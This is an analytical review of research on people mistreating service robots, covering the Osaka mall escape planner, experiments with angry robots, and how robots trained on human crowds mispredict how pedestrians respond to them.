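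For each of several places the robot could go, the planner then simulates the next 60 seconds in the hall 50 times, starting from where people are now. It needs many runs because passers-by stop unpredictably. Three children might join the robot in one run and walk past it in the next. Comparing ten destinations this way takes more than eight hours of simulated time, and the robot has to finish before the real children start misbehaving.

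Finally, the planner uses the statistical model to estimate the probability of abuse in the simulated outcomes, and sends the robot where that probability should fall soonest. The robot therefore tends to move toward parents or into busy areas.

If a child has stopped in front of the robot and two more are coming, the robot could go to a quiet end of the hall or to a shop entrance where several parents are waiting. The children could stay with it as long as they liked at the quiet end. Most of the people it meets near the shop entrance will be adults, who rarely stop, and the children's own parents may take them away. The robot chooses where to go by comparing simulated outcomes. IEEE Spectrum fairly summarizes the result as escaping in the direction of taller people, though the robot might choose somewhere else in a different crowd.

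The quality of that choice depends on how realistically the simulated people behave. Programmers have to specify much of that behavior, as an earlier simulator by Shiomi and colleagues at the same laboratory shows. Its pedestrians follow a version of the social force model in which two walkers repel each other. The strength of the repulsion depends on how close they will come if neither changes velocity, a measure much like the minimal predicted distance. Each simulated person also belongs to one of the four groups in the table of 266 paths.

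People who stop to talk turn toward the robot when it is within ten metres and in view, walk straight up to it and stop 0.89 metres away. The 2015 study uses the same distance for people who interact with the robot. People who stop to watch do so from 2.38 metres away. Those who only slow down walk at 62% of their normal speed while within four metres of the robot. Shiomi and colleagues took the ten metres from the range of vision in their social force model, and the other numbers from the paths they recorded in the mall.

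To find out how strongly people avoid the robot, Shiomi and colleagues had 14 volunteers walk toward it nine times each while it drove straight at them at 0.7 metres per second. The volunteers knew it would not change course. In the model, the push from another party has a strength *A* and a range *B*. A larger *B* means the push fades more slowly with distance.

| Who the walker is avoiding | Strength (*A*) | Range (*B*) |
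|---|---|---|
| Another person | 1.13 | 0.71 |
| The robot | 0.62 | 1.07 |

The fitted push from the robot is weaker at its source than the push from another person, but it reaches further. Shiomi and colleagues had expected people to avoid the robot more strongly than they avoid each other, but did not clearly see this. This fits Vassallo and colleagues' finding that walkers avoid a robot much as they avoid a person once it is settled who goes first. In a head-on meeting, nobody has to go first.

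The simulator needed only small changes to represent people who were trying to get past the robot, but it needed new rules for people who weren't. If everyone in a simulation were on their way somewhere, as in most simulated crowds that steer by ORCA, no child would walk up to a robot and stay there. The escape planner would then be useless, because every destination would look equally safe.

The Osaka team had used this kind of planning before for a different purpose. In *Simulation-Based Behavior Planning to Prevent Congestion of Pedestrians Around a Robot*, Kidokoro, Kanda and colleagues designed a robot to anticipate crowding and plan its behaviour to avoid attracting crowds in narrow spaces, where the people around it get in the way of those who want to pass.

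Protecting the robot can conflict with keeping pedestrians moving. A robot that heads for busy areas to get away from children may bring them with it, and a few children around a robot at a shop entrance could hold up everyone else. The Osaka trial measured how well the planner protected the robot. To judge whether the planner was good for the mall, the researchers would also have to measure how much it delayed pedestrians.

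### Forty minutes with the planner

The team tested the planner in the mall, running the robot for 40 minutes with it and 40 minutes without it.

| | Without the planner | With the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Children who approached | 31 | 26 |
| Children who abused the robot | 7 (23%) | 1 (4%) |
| Robot's mean speed (millimetres per second) | 261 | 321 |

A child abused the robot about once every six minutes without the planner, but only one child did so in the whole session with the planner. The robot also moved 23% faster on average, presumably because children blocked it less.

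The difference in abuse is large, but it is based on small counts. The researchers used a chi-squared test, which gave a *p* value below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. That test relies on an approximation that becomes unreliable when expected counts are low. Textbooks usually recommend expected counts of at least five, but if the planner had made no difference, we would expect about four abusive children in each session. Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation and gives a two-sided *p* value of about 0.06 on the same counts, just above the threshold.

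The small difference between p-values of 0.04 and 0.06 matters less than how few children the result depends on. If a second child had abused the robot in the session with the planner, even the chi-squared test would have given a p-value of about 0.12. The data are compatible with anything from almost no benefit to a reduction in abuse of about 36 percentage points.

Both tests also assume that each child acted independently, which is inconsistent with the researchers' own model. If one child's behaviour makes the next child more likely to join in, the seven abusive children might have come from two or three groups. One rowdy family that happened to be there for only the first session could then account for much of the difference. Alternating between the two versions every few minutes, over many days, would make the result much less likely to depend on who happened to be there.

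Still, there are good reasons to think the planner had some effect. The robot acted on a pattern the team had found in earlier observations, and the result went in the direction they predicted. The robot's higher speed also suggests an effect, but it isn't independent evidence, because being blocked by children slows the robot down.

Speed is also a poor measure of whether the robot was doing its job. A robot that drives quickly away from its patrol route raises its average speed without patrolling. Nishiwaki and colleagues make the same criticism of the escape method, which reduced abuse but required the robot to interrupt its task. They then tested whether a show of anger could discourage a child from blocking the robot in the first place.

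Forty minutes is also too short to find out whether children would learn to beat the planner. They had quickly learned to defeat a robot that pushed through. A child who noticed that the new robot always left when a group gathered could chase it around the hall, or stand between it and the nearest adults. Most mall visitors might never see the robot often enough to learn this, but children who come every weekend could. The model would then be out of date, because the team fitted it to children's behavior around a robot that did not run away.

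The planner also makes the robot avoid well-behaved children. Even in the session without it, 24 of the 31 children who approached the robot did not abuse it. Under the model, the chance of abuse is 23% when three others are present after 30 seconds, so a robot that leaves at that point will usually be leaving children who would not have abused it. That may be acceptable for a robot on patrol, but a robot meant to help visitors would be avoiding many of the people it was there to serve.

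## Why people mistreat robots, and what reduces it

The robot in the Osaka mall could get away from abusive children only by abandoning its patrol. A robot that has to stay at its work needs people to leave it alone, and how to achieve that depends on why some people abuse it. For *Why Do Children Abuse Robots?* (2016), Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues asked children in the mall why they had done it. Over 13 days, they obtained valid interviews with 23 children whose serious abuse of the robot had included physical contact. The children were five to nine years old, although Nishiwaki and colleagues put the youngest at four.

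Most of the children said they had been curious about how the robot would react or had enjoyed what they were doing. According to IEEE Spectrum, 74% of the 23 children described the robot as human-like and 13% as machine-like, which would be 17 and 3 children. About half believed the robot could perceive the abuse, and IEEE Spectrum reports that half thought the abuse was "stressful or painful" for it. These beliefs differ because a child might think a robot registers a kick, as a car alarm does, without thinking the kick hurts.

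The interviews are evidence against the idea that children kick a robot because they see it as a mere object. But they can't show that seeing a robot as human-like leads to abuse, because the researchers interviewed only children who had abused it. It is possible that three quarters of the children who walked past politely would also have called it human-like. The sample is also so small that "half" could mean anything from about 30% to 70% of children who abuse robots.

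Children's explanations of their own behaviour are also hard to interpret. A six-year-old who has just kicked a robot may tell an adult "I was curious" because it is an easy answer, and may not notice that he was copying his brother. He may not think he did anything wrong. An early report of the interviews, quoted in Improbable Research's *Little Kids versus (slightly bigger) Robots* (2015), defined abuse partly as "infringements on roles robots play", which could include a game of standing in a patrolling robot's way.

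### Curiosity, company and consequences

Researchers have found young people to be curious about robots both in public and in the laboratory. In *How safe are service robots in urban environments?*, Salvini, Ciaravella and colleagues (2010) describe a public demonstration in South Korea where young people were extremely curious about the robots and quite often treated them aggressively. When Nishiwaki and colleagues interviewed 23 other children after a laboratory experiment, 13 said they were curious about the robot's behaviour or amused by it. One said, "I felt sorry for [the robot], but I give priority to curiosity".

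Curiosity explains why a child starts mistreating a robot better than it explains why the child continues. Once the child has seen how the robot reacts to being blocked, standing in front of it reveals nothing new. The child may then kick it to see whether it does something different, or may simply be having fun. These motives call for different remedies, because a dull robot should disappoint a curious child, but friends can still make a game out of it.

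The evidence that children copy each other's abuse of robots comes mostly from observation. Yamada and colleagues, for example, saw abuse escalate gradually and become very hard to stop once several children had joined in, so they recommended preventing the first child's first abusive act. But this pattern doesn't prove imitation, because friends who arrive together may already be similarly inclined to misbehave. Testing for imitation would require an experiment that varies what a child sees others do.

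A lack of empathy explains the evidence less well. In the laboratory, 15 of the 23 children said at least some of the robots looked troubled. Four said they felt sorry for the robot, while two said they did not. Kate Darling, who wrote the IEEE Spectrum article, suggests that people may learn empathy for other beings as they grow up. She also describes children who held a talking Furby toy upside down and worried about hurting it, though they knew it was a toy. So at least some young children feel for a robot, but the feeling may be too weak to stop them mistreating it.

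Children may also mistreat robots because they expect to get away with it. One child told Nishiwaki and colleagues, "Robots do not hit, but a person might." The Osaka children mostly misbehaved when no adults were nearby, which fits this explanation, but adults also prevent mistreatment by leading children away. Researchers could separate the two effects by running the same robot on alternate days with and without an attendant who watches but does not step in.

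Adults also seem to feel freer to hurt a robot than a person. In *Exploring the abuse of robots*, Bartneck and Hu (2008) repeated Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment with a robot as the victim. An experimenter told participants to give the robot electric shocks, and they had fewer concerns about doing so than people have about abusing other people. Because they were following instructions, the experiment doesn't explain why anyone would attack a robot unprompted.

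### Whether a robot that seems to have a mind is safer

*Mindless Robots get Bullied* (2018), by Merel Keijsers and Christoph Bartneck, measured people's verbal abuse of a virtual robot. The less mind participants saw in the robot, the more aggressively they responded, but a human-like design did not by itself predict aggression. If people hurt robots because they see no mind in them, designers could protect a robot by making it seem to think and feel.

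People who hurt another person tend to see the victim as less able to think and feel, which makes the harm easier to justify, as Keijsers, Bartneck and Eyssel explain in *Pay Them No Mind* (2021). Someone who has decided to insult a robot may likewise see less of a mind in it, so the link between mind and abuse could run in either direction. To get around this problem, Keijsers and colleagues told some participants that a robot had feelings and others that it only appeared to.

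In an online experiment, 193 people read about someone mistreating a robot, for example by insulting it or by switching it off when it had asked to stay on. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they condemned this. The average was 3.27 among those who had read that the robot could think and feel, and 2.96 among the rest. The difference is small, and both averages are below the midpoint.

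The researchers then had 67 people spend ten minutes with Vector, a toy robot small enough to hold in one hand. Participants tried a list of commands and actions, including calling it a bad robot and shaking it upside down. People who had read that Vector had a mind again condemned mistreatment more, scoring 3.98 on a five-point scale compared with 3.57 for the others.

Participants also chose one of four reviews to display publicly beside the robot. All four were positive, but two were more condescending, and the researchers treated choosing one of those as humiliating the robot. People who believed Vector had a mind were no less likely to choose a condescending review. Strangely, people who condemned mistreatment more strongly were more likely to choose one, with each extra point of condemnation roughly tripling the odds.

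The choice of reviews probably explains this result. One of the condescending reviews describes Vector as "a silly little robot", but the other calls it "an adorable robot companion". Someone who had grown fond of Vector might well choose the second, and would also object to anyone mistreating it. Keijsers and colleagues acknowledge that participants may not have meant to humiliate the robot. So the experiment shows that belief in a robot's mind changes what people approve of, but it provides little evidence about whether they would kick the robot.

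Earlier experiments reviewed by Keijsers and colleagues conflict. People were less willing to make a small humanoid knock down a tower it had just built if it protested emotionally. They also hesitated longer before hitting a bug-like robot if they had heard a story about its personality. But in another experiment, people who were about to switch off a robot hesitated longest when it objected without having behaved socially beforehand. Hesitating longer also doesn't necessarily mean that people will stop, and most of the children who kicked the robot in the Osaka mall considered it human-like.

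### When adults attack robots

Adults have plenty of opportunities to attack robots now that delivery companies use them in many American cities. The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first* (2026) reports that people have kicked, beaten and defaced them. Billy Penn, a Philadelphia news site, reported in 2026 that within three weeks of Uber Eats robots arriving in the city, videos had appeared of people sitting on them, spraying graffiti on them and kicking one over. In late 2025, a company in Austin sued the streamer IShowSpeed over damage to its humanoid robot, "Rizzbot", during a livestream.

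These cases show that attacks happen in many places, but not how common attacks are. People rarely post videos of uneventful deliveries. Calculating a rate also requires the number of trips, or the hours that robots spent among people, and delivery companies are best placed to publish those figures.

In the Pittsburgh pilot, residents and operators reported at least 13 hostile acts in about 1,400 trips, or roughly one every 110 trips. This rough estimate comes from one city in 2021, and the true rate may be higher because people don't report every incident. Even at the reported rate, a company whose fleet makes 10,000 trips a day would face about 90 hostile acts daily.

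In her doctoral dissertation at Temple University, *From Fiction to Friction*, Lindsay Ouellette tested two motives for kicking a robot. People might kick a robot because they think it deserves to be kicked, for example when it malfunctions or gets in their way, or because they gain something, in this case $100. Ouellette told the news site Billy Penn that she had expected malfunctions to provoke more aggression, but the money had a much stronger effect. Human-like features did not protect the robot.

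People on the street are rarely offered $100 to kick a robot, and a researcher who offers the money also implies that kicking is allowed. But online attention may be a similar reward, and according to Billy Penn, it is a big motive for people who film themselves. If so, making the robot less irritating would do little to stop them. Ouellette's former adviser, the psychologist Donald Hantula, thinks some vandalism happens regardless of the target. Cities could test this by checking whether damage to bus stops and street signs falls when delivery robots arrive.

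Some adults attack robots for political reasons. *Robot vandalism a senseless act* examines the burning of Waymo cars in Los Angeles in 2025, the vandalism of a Knightscope K5 security robot in San Francisco in 2017, and the destruction of the hitchhiking robot hitchBOT in Philadelphia in 2015. It argues that some attacks like these are part of wider social and political struggles. Attackers may see the same robot differently, so calling an attack political requires evidence about the people involved.

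*78-Year-Old Woman Hauled Off In Handcuffs After Blocking Delivery Robot* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a retired professor who peacefully blocked a delivery robot to protest against the fleet in her neighbourhood, and who was willing to risk arrest. Like the children in Osaka, she obstructed the robot, but she did it because she objected to its presence on the street. Neither a friendlier face nor a fear of penalties would have answered her objection.

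### An angry robot

Since changing the robot's words had failed in the mall, Nishiwaki and colleagues tried making the robot express anger. They showed ten members of their laboratory videos of the Osaka abuse, asked how they would react in the robot's place, and used the answers to design three kinds of anger. When furious, the robot shouted, talked fast, turned from side to side and swung its arm. When quietly angry, it looked down, lowered the pitch of its voice and said it was getting angry. When scolding, it pointed at the child and lectured in adult language. A survey of 112 adults confirmed that people saw all three as angry.

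The robot's anger *a* runs from 0 to 100. After *t* seconds, it changes to

$$a_{\text{new}}=\begin{cases}\min(100,\;a+2t) & \text{while someone blocks the robot}\\ \max(0,\;a-0.5t) & \text{while nobody does}\end{cases}$$

The robot becomes mildly angry at 65 and strongly angry at 95. A child who stands in front of a calm robot therefore gets only polite requests for the first 32 seconds, then mild anger, and strong anger after about 48 seconds. If the child then leaves, the robot takes at least a minute to become calm again. The researchers made anger fade more slowly than it builds because human anger does.

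They tested the robot on 23 children aged seven to nine, using the same model as in the mall. Each child did six minutes of arithmetic, then took a six-minute break in a room the robot was patrolling. An adult working with the researchers stood in the robot's way, invited the child to try it, and withdrew to a corner once the child had seen how the robot reacted. Each child went through this routine four times, with a calm robot and with each kind of anger, in varying order. The robot wore a different hat and name tag each time so that it would seem like a new robot.

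Left to themselves, children blocked the calm robot an average of 4.65 times per session and the furious robot 2.91 times, or 37% fewer. Nishiwaki and colleagues found no significant reduction with quiet or scolding anger. (The paper's overall test statistic doesn't match its *p* value, so the averages are a better guide.) The difference may understate the effect of fury, because the adult encouraged any child who wasn't interacting with the robot after three minutes, and again after five. Children who had been scared off were more likely to get this encouragement.

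However, the robot's anger did not significantly reduce the total time children spent blocking it. For a robot with work to do, total time matters more than the number of obstructions, since one long obstruction can delay it as much as several short ones. Nishiwaki and colleagues point out that a few children blocked the robot for very long periods whatever it did. Those children are the most likely to go on to abuse a robot in public, and the robot's anger did not seem to deter them.

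The experiment also can't establish that fury works better than scolding. Children blocked the furious robot significantly less than the calm one, but the direct comparison between the furious and scolding robots was not significant. The researchers suspect that fury worked because it was frightening, which the interviews support only weakly:

| Robot's manner | Children who called it angry | Children who called it scary | Children who called it kind or polite |
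|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 4 | 0 | 14 |
| Furious | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Quiet anger | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| Scolding | 9 | 7 | 0 |

Nine children called the furious robot scary, and seven called the scolding one scary. These counts include only children who happened to say so in conversation, so others may have been afraid without mentioning it.

Bartneck and Hu found that people were less destructive toward a robot that seemed intelligent. But children in Kyoto rated the scolding robot as more intelligent than the furious one and did not block it less. Nishiwaki and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the earlier experiment studied young adults rather than children, or because blocking a robot is different from destroying one.

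An adult had invited these children to block the robot, so the experiment may have measured how long they kept up a permitted game. Nishiwaki and colleagues reply that most children paid the adult almost no attention once they were alone with the robot, and that children in public also often start blocking robots after watching someone else do it. The children often followed closely behind the robot, which it did not treat as obstruction. The paper doesn't compare how often they did this with each version of the robot, so we can't tell whether fury ended the game or led the children to follow the robot instead of blocking it.

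Children might also get used to the anger. Some already enjoyed it, and one found it "a little amusing". Children who met the robot repeatedly could learn that nothing happens when it gets angry, as children in Osaka did with the robot that pushed through. The self-driving car that punished bullies, by contrast, could cost them money.

### Bystanders and guards

A robot that can't enforce its own requests might get help from other people. Nishiwaki and colleagues cite an experiment by Tan and colleagues as evidence that a robot's emotional reactions can prompt bystanders to intervene. In that experiment, a person working with the researchers abused a small robot during a game. But according to Keijsers and colleagues, participants were, if anything, marginally more likely to object when the robot had shown no emotion throughout. The experiment is therefore weak support for giving robots emotions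 to attract help.

Connolly and colleagues had more success with a group of robots. When one was mistreated, the others reacted, which prompted people to help it. But both experiments took place in a laboratory with small robots and only two people present. In a busy mall, each bystander may leave helping to somebody else, as many passers-by did with the stuck robot in Sydney.

Witnesses can also make mistreatment worse. Times Higher Education's *Revealing Psychological Pathways Shaping Behavior of Customer Witnessing Robot Mistreatment*, an article sponsored by Hanyang University, describes research by Taeshik Gong on customers who see someone mistreat a service robot. Some come to regard rudeness as normal, while others feel empathy and behave more kindly. The response depends partly on how human-like the robot is and how much the witness cares about being moral. If a robot calls attention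 to its mistreatment, some witnesses could therefore copy the behavior while others help.

Another approach is to give the robot a role that people already obey. In *Design of Moral Interactions for Service Robots in Public Environments*, Edirisinghe (2024) designed a robot that looked and behaved like a professional security guard. It managed queues at a public event for ten days, showing visitors where to go and admonishing those who broke the rules. Many complied, although some ignored it, and most of the visitors interviewed had a favourable impression of it.

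Edirisinghe also ran a robot in a shop for 13 days, where it guided customers and politely admonished them when necessary. Many customers and staff liked it, though a few customers preferred to be admonished by a person. A third robot spent 11 days in a hat shop making friendly remarks about what customers were doing, partly so they would know it was paying attention. Customers mostly liked this robot too, but Edirisinghe could not tell whether it prevented any bad behaviour.

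These trials tested whether people follow a robot's instructions, which is a different problem from preventing abuse. A visitor in a queue usually wants the queue to work, whereas a child blocking a robot for fun wants to see what it does next. To find out whether a guard's uniform protects a robot, researchers would have to run the same robot alternately with and without the uniform in a place where children already abuse it.

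### Whether a robot should frighten a child

Nishiwaki and colleagues discuss whether robots should express anger at people at all. One objection is that nobody should build a machine to scare children, even if that is the best way to protect the robot. Adults could instead teach children not to abuse robots, as they teach them not to mistreat animals. It is also unclear who would be responsible if a robot badly frightened a child.

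The researchers argue for letting robots show anger because abusing robots may make people less sensitive to cruelty toward each other, though their experiment did not test this. They think a limited show of anger might be acceptable in a school with a bullying problem if parents and teachers agreed to it. The argument is weaker in a mall, where parents have not agreed to let a machine discipline their children.

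They also compare the robot with a dog, which people expect to get angry if somebody keeps poking it. The comparison helps explain why children understand the robot's show of anger, but it doesn't justify using it. A dog's anger protects an animal that can suffer, while the robot's owner has it act angry to protect equipment and keep a service running. Those aims are legitimate, but a faster patrol is a weak reason to frighten a child.

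The robot can also show anger at the wrong person. It gets angrier the longer someone stands in its way, whatever the reason, so a lost child who stopped there to look for a parent would face mild anger after 32 seconds and fury after 48. Edirisinghe made "zero erroneous admonishments" a design principle for the shop robot, and the principle matters even more for a robot that shouts.

Nishiwaki and colleagues recommend trying other methods first and letting the robot's anger build more slowly than it did in their experiment, where time was short. If it rose at a quarter of the speed, a child would have more than two minutes before the robot became even mildly angry. That would spare most children who were standing there innocently, but it would also let a child who was blocking the robot for fun carry on for that long.

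## How training on human crowds misleads a robot

When a robot and a person are about to cross paths, the robot has to go or wait, and the better choice depends on whether the person will give way. A robot trained on human crowds estimates this from encounters between people. If people treat the robot differently than they treat each other, the estimate will be wrong, and recording more human crowds won't correct it.

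### The probability a robot learns and the one it needs

Let *s* be the situation, such as where both parties are and how fast they are moving, and let *a* be what the person does next. Recordings of human crowds give the probability

$$P(a\mid s,\ \text{the other party is a person})$$

but a robot at work needs

$$P(a\mid s,\ \text{the other party is this robot, with policy }\pi)$$

The policy π matters because people respond to how a robot moves and what they expect it to do next. If one robot always stops and an otherwise identical one pushes ahead, people in the same corridor will soon behave differently around each.

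More data can correct many kinds of distribution shift, such as a move to a country where people keep to the other side. But more recordings of people meeting people only give a more precise estimate of how people respond to each other, when the robot needs to predict how they respond to a robot. Santjoko, Cinun and colleagues (2026) call this problem "human–robot interaction distribution shift" in *Learning When to Adapt*. They add that responses to a robot also vary between people, between places and over time, so a single correction for all robots would not solve it.

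An invented example shows what the error costs. Suppose a delivery robot and a person are about to meet where two hospital corridors cross. If the robot waits, it loses *w* seconds. If it goes and the person yields, it loses nothing. If it goes and the person keeps walking, it has to brake hard and back away from somebody it has startled, which its designers count as a loss of *C* seconds. If *q* is the chance that the person yields, going costs (1 − *q*)*C* on average, so the robot should go only when

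$$(1-q)\,C<w,\qquad\text{or}\qquad q>1-\frac{w}{C}$$

With a *w* of 3 seconds and a *C* of 20, the robot should go only if *q* is above 0.85.

| Learned *q* | True *q* | What the robot does | Average cost | Cost of the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.60 | Goes | 8 seconds | 3 seconds (waiting) |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | Waits | 3 seconds | 1 second (going) |

The robot wastes 5 seconds here if it expects too much cooperation and 2 seconds if it expects too little. In the worst case, where nobody yields, a robot that goes wastes 17 seconds, while a robot that waits can never waste more than 3. This is a good reason to prefer caution, but the robot still loses more time to caution overall if it expects too little cooperation more than two and a half times as often as it expects too much.

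A large error can also be harmless, because an error matters only if it puts the estimate on the wrong side of 0.85. A robot that has learned 0.5 when the true value is 0.8 will wait, which is the right choice.

### When both sides wait

In the example, waiting always takes 3 seconds, but that is true only if the person keeps walking. In human crowds, whoever is slightly ahead usually goes first, so a robot trained on them will slow down for a person with a small lead. But in Vassallo and colleagues' experiments, people gave up 40% of their leads to a robot that held its course, and 13% to one that made room. If the robot slows down and the person does too, both end up waiting.

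Suppose the person decides whether to stop before seeing what the robot does, and stops with probability *q*. If the robot also waits, they stand there for another *T* seconds on average before the person gives up and walks on. Waiting then costs *w* + *qT*, and going is better when

$$q>\frac{C-w}{C+T}$$

When *T* is 10 seconds, the threshold falls from 0.85 to 0.57. If the true *q* is 0.6, the robot loses 9 seconds by waiting and 8 by going, so waiting, the polite choice, is now slightly worse.

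The robot could do better than either by waiting briefly and then looking again. Once the person has stopped, the chance that they will let the robot through is much higher than 0.6, and the robot can start to creep forward. A policy trained on human crowds may not do this, because people usually resolve standoffs quickly and the recordings will contain few long ones. It may keep predicting that the person ahead is about to walk.

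Restarting is also risky, as the mother and child in the airport found. If each side has a 50% chance of starting to move each second, there is a 50% chance that exactly one of them moves in a given second, but also a 25% chance that both do.

### What recordings of crowds leave out

Agrawal and colleagues counted the paths that a robot had influenced in their own dataset, PeRoI, and in two widely used ones:

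| Dataset | Paths | Paths influenced by a robot | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | 750 | 0 | 0% |
| JRDB | 1,786 | 28 | 1.6% |
| PeRoI | 18,669 | 3,071 | 16.5% |

ETH, a standard benchmark for predicting pedestrians' paths, has no examples of people changing their path for a robot, because no robot was there. The JRDB dataset has very few, even though its sensors were on a robot that an operator drove around. One reason may be that many of the people recorded were hardly moving, and someone standing in a queue, for example, has no path to change. The median speed was 0.25 metres per second.

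The figure for PeRoI overstates how many people visibly responded to a robot. It is close to the 3,208 paths that the researchers recorded with a robot present, but about two thirds of those people walked on without a visible response. Going by the published percentages, only about 1,080 people, or 6% of the dataset, avoided or approached a robot.

A predictor trained on ETH can't learn how a robot differs from a person, so engineers typically treat the robot as another pedestrian. *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds* (Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa, 2023) did this with S-GAN, a neural network that predicts the paths of everyone in a scene together. The network therefore also predicted where the robot would go if it were a person. Whenever the robot's planner chose a different path, the predictions for the people nearby no longer matched what the robot was doing.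 Poddar and colleagues added a penalty for leaving the predicted path, but they think the planner's other objectives sometimes outweighed it.

Adding data from robots doesn't automatically help. In pilot tests for *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026), participants preferred the robot when its predictor had learned from a street scene without robots rather than from JRDB. JRDB has only 28 paths influenced by a robot, so it could teach a predictor little about how people respond to robots.

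Agrawal and colleagues report that adding PeRoI to the training data cut another predictor's average error from 0.20 to 0.17 metres. But they left the robot's influence out of that test, so the improvement shows that more walking data helps and is weak evidence of how people respond to robots.

### Simulated people who never react, or always do

Simulation designers can choose how people respond to the robot, and most choose one of two extremes. *Crowd-Robot Interaction* (2018) introduced CrowdNav, a simulator in which pedestrians steer by ORCA and the robot can be invisible or visible to them. Pedestrians always avoid each other, but they ignore the robot when it is invisible and share the work of avoiding a collision with it when it is visible. The paper describes the visible setting as more realistic and the invisible one as a clean test of the robot's own reasoning.

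The invisible setting became common practice for a different reason. A robot trained among people who always make room can earn a high reward by driving straight at them. *Decentralized Structural-RNN for Robot Crowd Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) made the simulated people ignore the robot to prevent "an extremely aggressive policy" that forces everyone to yield. *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) uses the setting for a similar reason, with 20 pedestrians in a 12-metre square. It also found that the benchmark let robots leave the square, which could make a policy look better than it was.

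In the worked example's terms, a robot learns a *q* of zero if it trains among people who ignore it, and a *q* close to one if it trains among cooperative pedestrians. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, tested each kind of robot in the other kind of crowd. They trained three copies of a policy in each setting, then ran every copy through 1,250 episodes in both settings. Santjoko and colleagues later made the same comparison with a policy based on Yao and colleagues' method, so the two sets of results are not fully independent.

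| Pedestrians in training | Pedestrians in the test | Success, Yao and colleagues | Success, Santjoko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the robot | Ignore the robot | 96.9% | 97.2% |
| Ignore the robot | Make room | 99.9% | 100% |
| Make room | Ignore the robot | 50.5% | 59.5% |
| Make room | Make room | 99.1% | 99.2% |

Robots that had learned to rely on people's cooperation collided in 40 to 50% of episodes when people did not cooperate, while robots that had learned not to expect it rarely collided, whether or not people cooperated. Yao and colleagues conclude that designers should train robots among people who ignore them, since some real pedestrians will be looking at their phones.

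Santjoko and colleagues measured how much this caution lengthens the robot's trip, which success rates alone don't show. Among people who made room, the cautious robot travelled 16.19 metres on average and took 16.2 seconds to reach its goal, compared with 10.66 metres and 10.7 seconds for the robot that expected cooperation. The cautious robot's trip was about 50% longer, but expecting cooperation causes crashes when people don't make room.

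The collision rates don't predict those in real corridors, because these simulated pedestrians walk on as if nothing were there. Real people who don't care about a robot will still usually avoid walking into it, as they would a chair. The cooperative pedestrians are unrealistic too. Poddar and colleagues cite an earlier finding that, in a simulated ORCA crowd, an agent that made no attempt to avoid anyone was safer than the ORCA agents, because the others got out of its way so readily. A designer who tested a robot only in that crowd might conclude that it does best by not trying to avoid people.

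Both settings also leave out the standoff. A pedestrian who ignores the robot never stops to let it pass, so the robot gets no practice at noticing that someone is waiting for it. These crowds also include no one who walks up to the robot out of curiosity or blocks its way, as children did in Osaka.

### Driving a robot through a real crowd

Researchers can record real responses by driving a robot among people who don't know it is part of a study. *Learning Strategies for Successful Crowd Navigation* (Daulatabad and Nath, 2024) argues for this because it considers it "very unlikely" that people behave around robots as they do around each other. The team used a joystick to steer a wheeled robot up and down a university hallway before, during and after classes, while a camera on the floor above filmed everyone. They then trained a network to reproduce the operators' speed and turning from a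 map of the people nearby. They tested only how closely the network's outputs matched the operators' choices, which can't show whether people would respond the same way to the robot when the network is driving it.

*Socially CompliAnt Navigation Dataset (SCAND)* (Karnan, Nair and colleagues, 2022) provides much more data of this kind. Four people drove a four-legged and a wheeled robot around a university campus in Texas for 8.7 hours, covering 25 miles. Some of the driving took place on two days when crowds gathered for football games. The passers-by met a real robot, so these recordings avoid the main fault of ETH.

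However, they also met its driver, who always walked about two metres behind the robot. Like the researchers in *A Service Robot in the Wild* and the adults in the Osaka mall, a driver may discourage behaviour that an unattended robot will have to cope with. Karnan and colleagues labelled 12 kinds of social interaction in their recordings, such as overtaking, crossing a queue and waiting for someone to open a door. None covers a person who blocks or tests the robot, so a user of the dataset can't easily find such cases even if some occurred.

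The driver's style is another problem, because people respond to how the robot is driven. Karnan and colleagues trained a network to identify which of two drivers was controlling a robot on the same route, using ten seconds of sensor data and joystick commands. It was right 74% of the time. If one driver goes through gaps that another would leave, the people nearby will be responding to different behavior. A robot that learns from both drivers but moves differently from either will meet responses that aren't in its training data.

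Nguyen, Nazeri and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Human-Like Social Robot Navigation*, point out that nobody knows how people's reactions change when an operator follows a robot. Instead of using a robot, they had thirteen people wear a helmet fitted with a robot's sensors and walk about 100 kilometres in total through campuses, shopping centres and streets around Washington. This is cheaper than driving a robot and produced 20 hours of data. But passers-by were responding to a person in a helmet, so the recordings again show how likely people are to react in a given way to another person, not to a robot.

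### People who adapt to the robot

Even perfect recordings of an unattended robot would go out of date if people learned how it behaves. In the hospital example, suppose 80% of people would yield to the robot at first, which is below the 85% threshold, so the robot waits. People notice that it always waits and yield less often, and *q* falls to, say, 50%. New recordings then support even more caution. If 90% had yielded at first, the robot would have gone, people would have learned to expect this, and *q* might have risen to 95%. A small initial difference can therefore lead to opposite habits, and new data will seem to confirm whichever habit the robot has.

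A robot that always waits also can't learn from its own records what would happen if it went, so it sometimes has to go to find out. It can test this fairly safely by creeping forward a little and watching what the person does. A designer has to build this test in, because a policy that only repeats its best guess will never run it.

The predictor in *Resource and Response Aware Path Planning for Long-term Autonomy of Ground Robots* (2021) was trained on pedestrians near vehicles with visible human operators. In their tests, the researchers asked participants to treat a mobile robot as if a person were operating it, but doubted that they would behave as the pedestrians had. They also expected even the original pedestrians' responses to change as they got to know a robot, and suggested continuously updating the predictor using the difference between predicted and actual movements.

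It is unclear how fast people adapt to robots outside games and simulations. *A Service Robot in the Wild* reports anecdotally that colleagues with experience of robots were more confident around one than those without. But in *Safe Spot* (2024), an experiment with a four-legged robot, earlier in-person experience was unrelated to how much room people left in head-on meetings or how early they resolved the conflict between their paths. People with experience rated the robot slightly less safe, at 3.3 compared with 3.5.

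This result is weak evidence against adaptation. Some participants said they grew more comfortable over the trials, while others lost confidence after seeing the robot stumble, and these opposite changes would cancel out in an average. People can also have met a robot before without knowing that this one always stops. The players whom Cooper and colleagues' car punished had learned something specific about its policy, and many changed their behaviour after one round.

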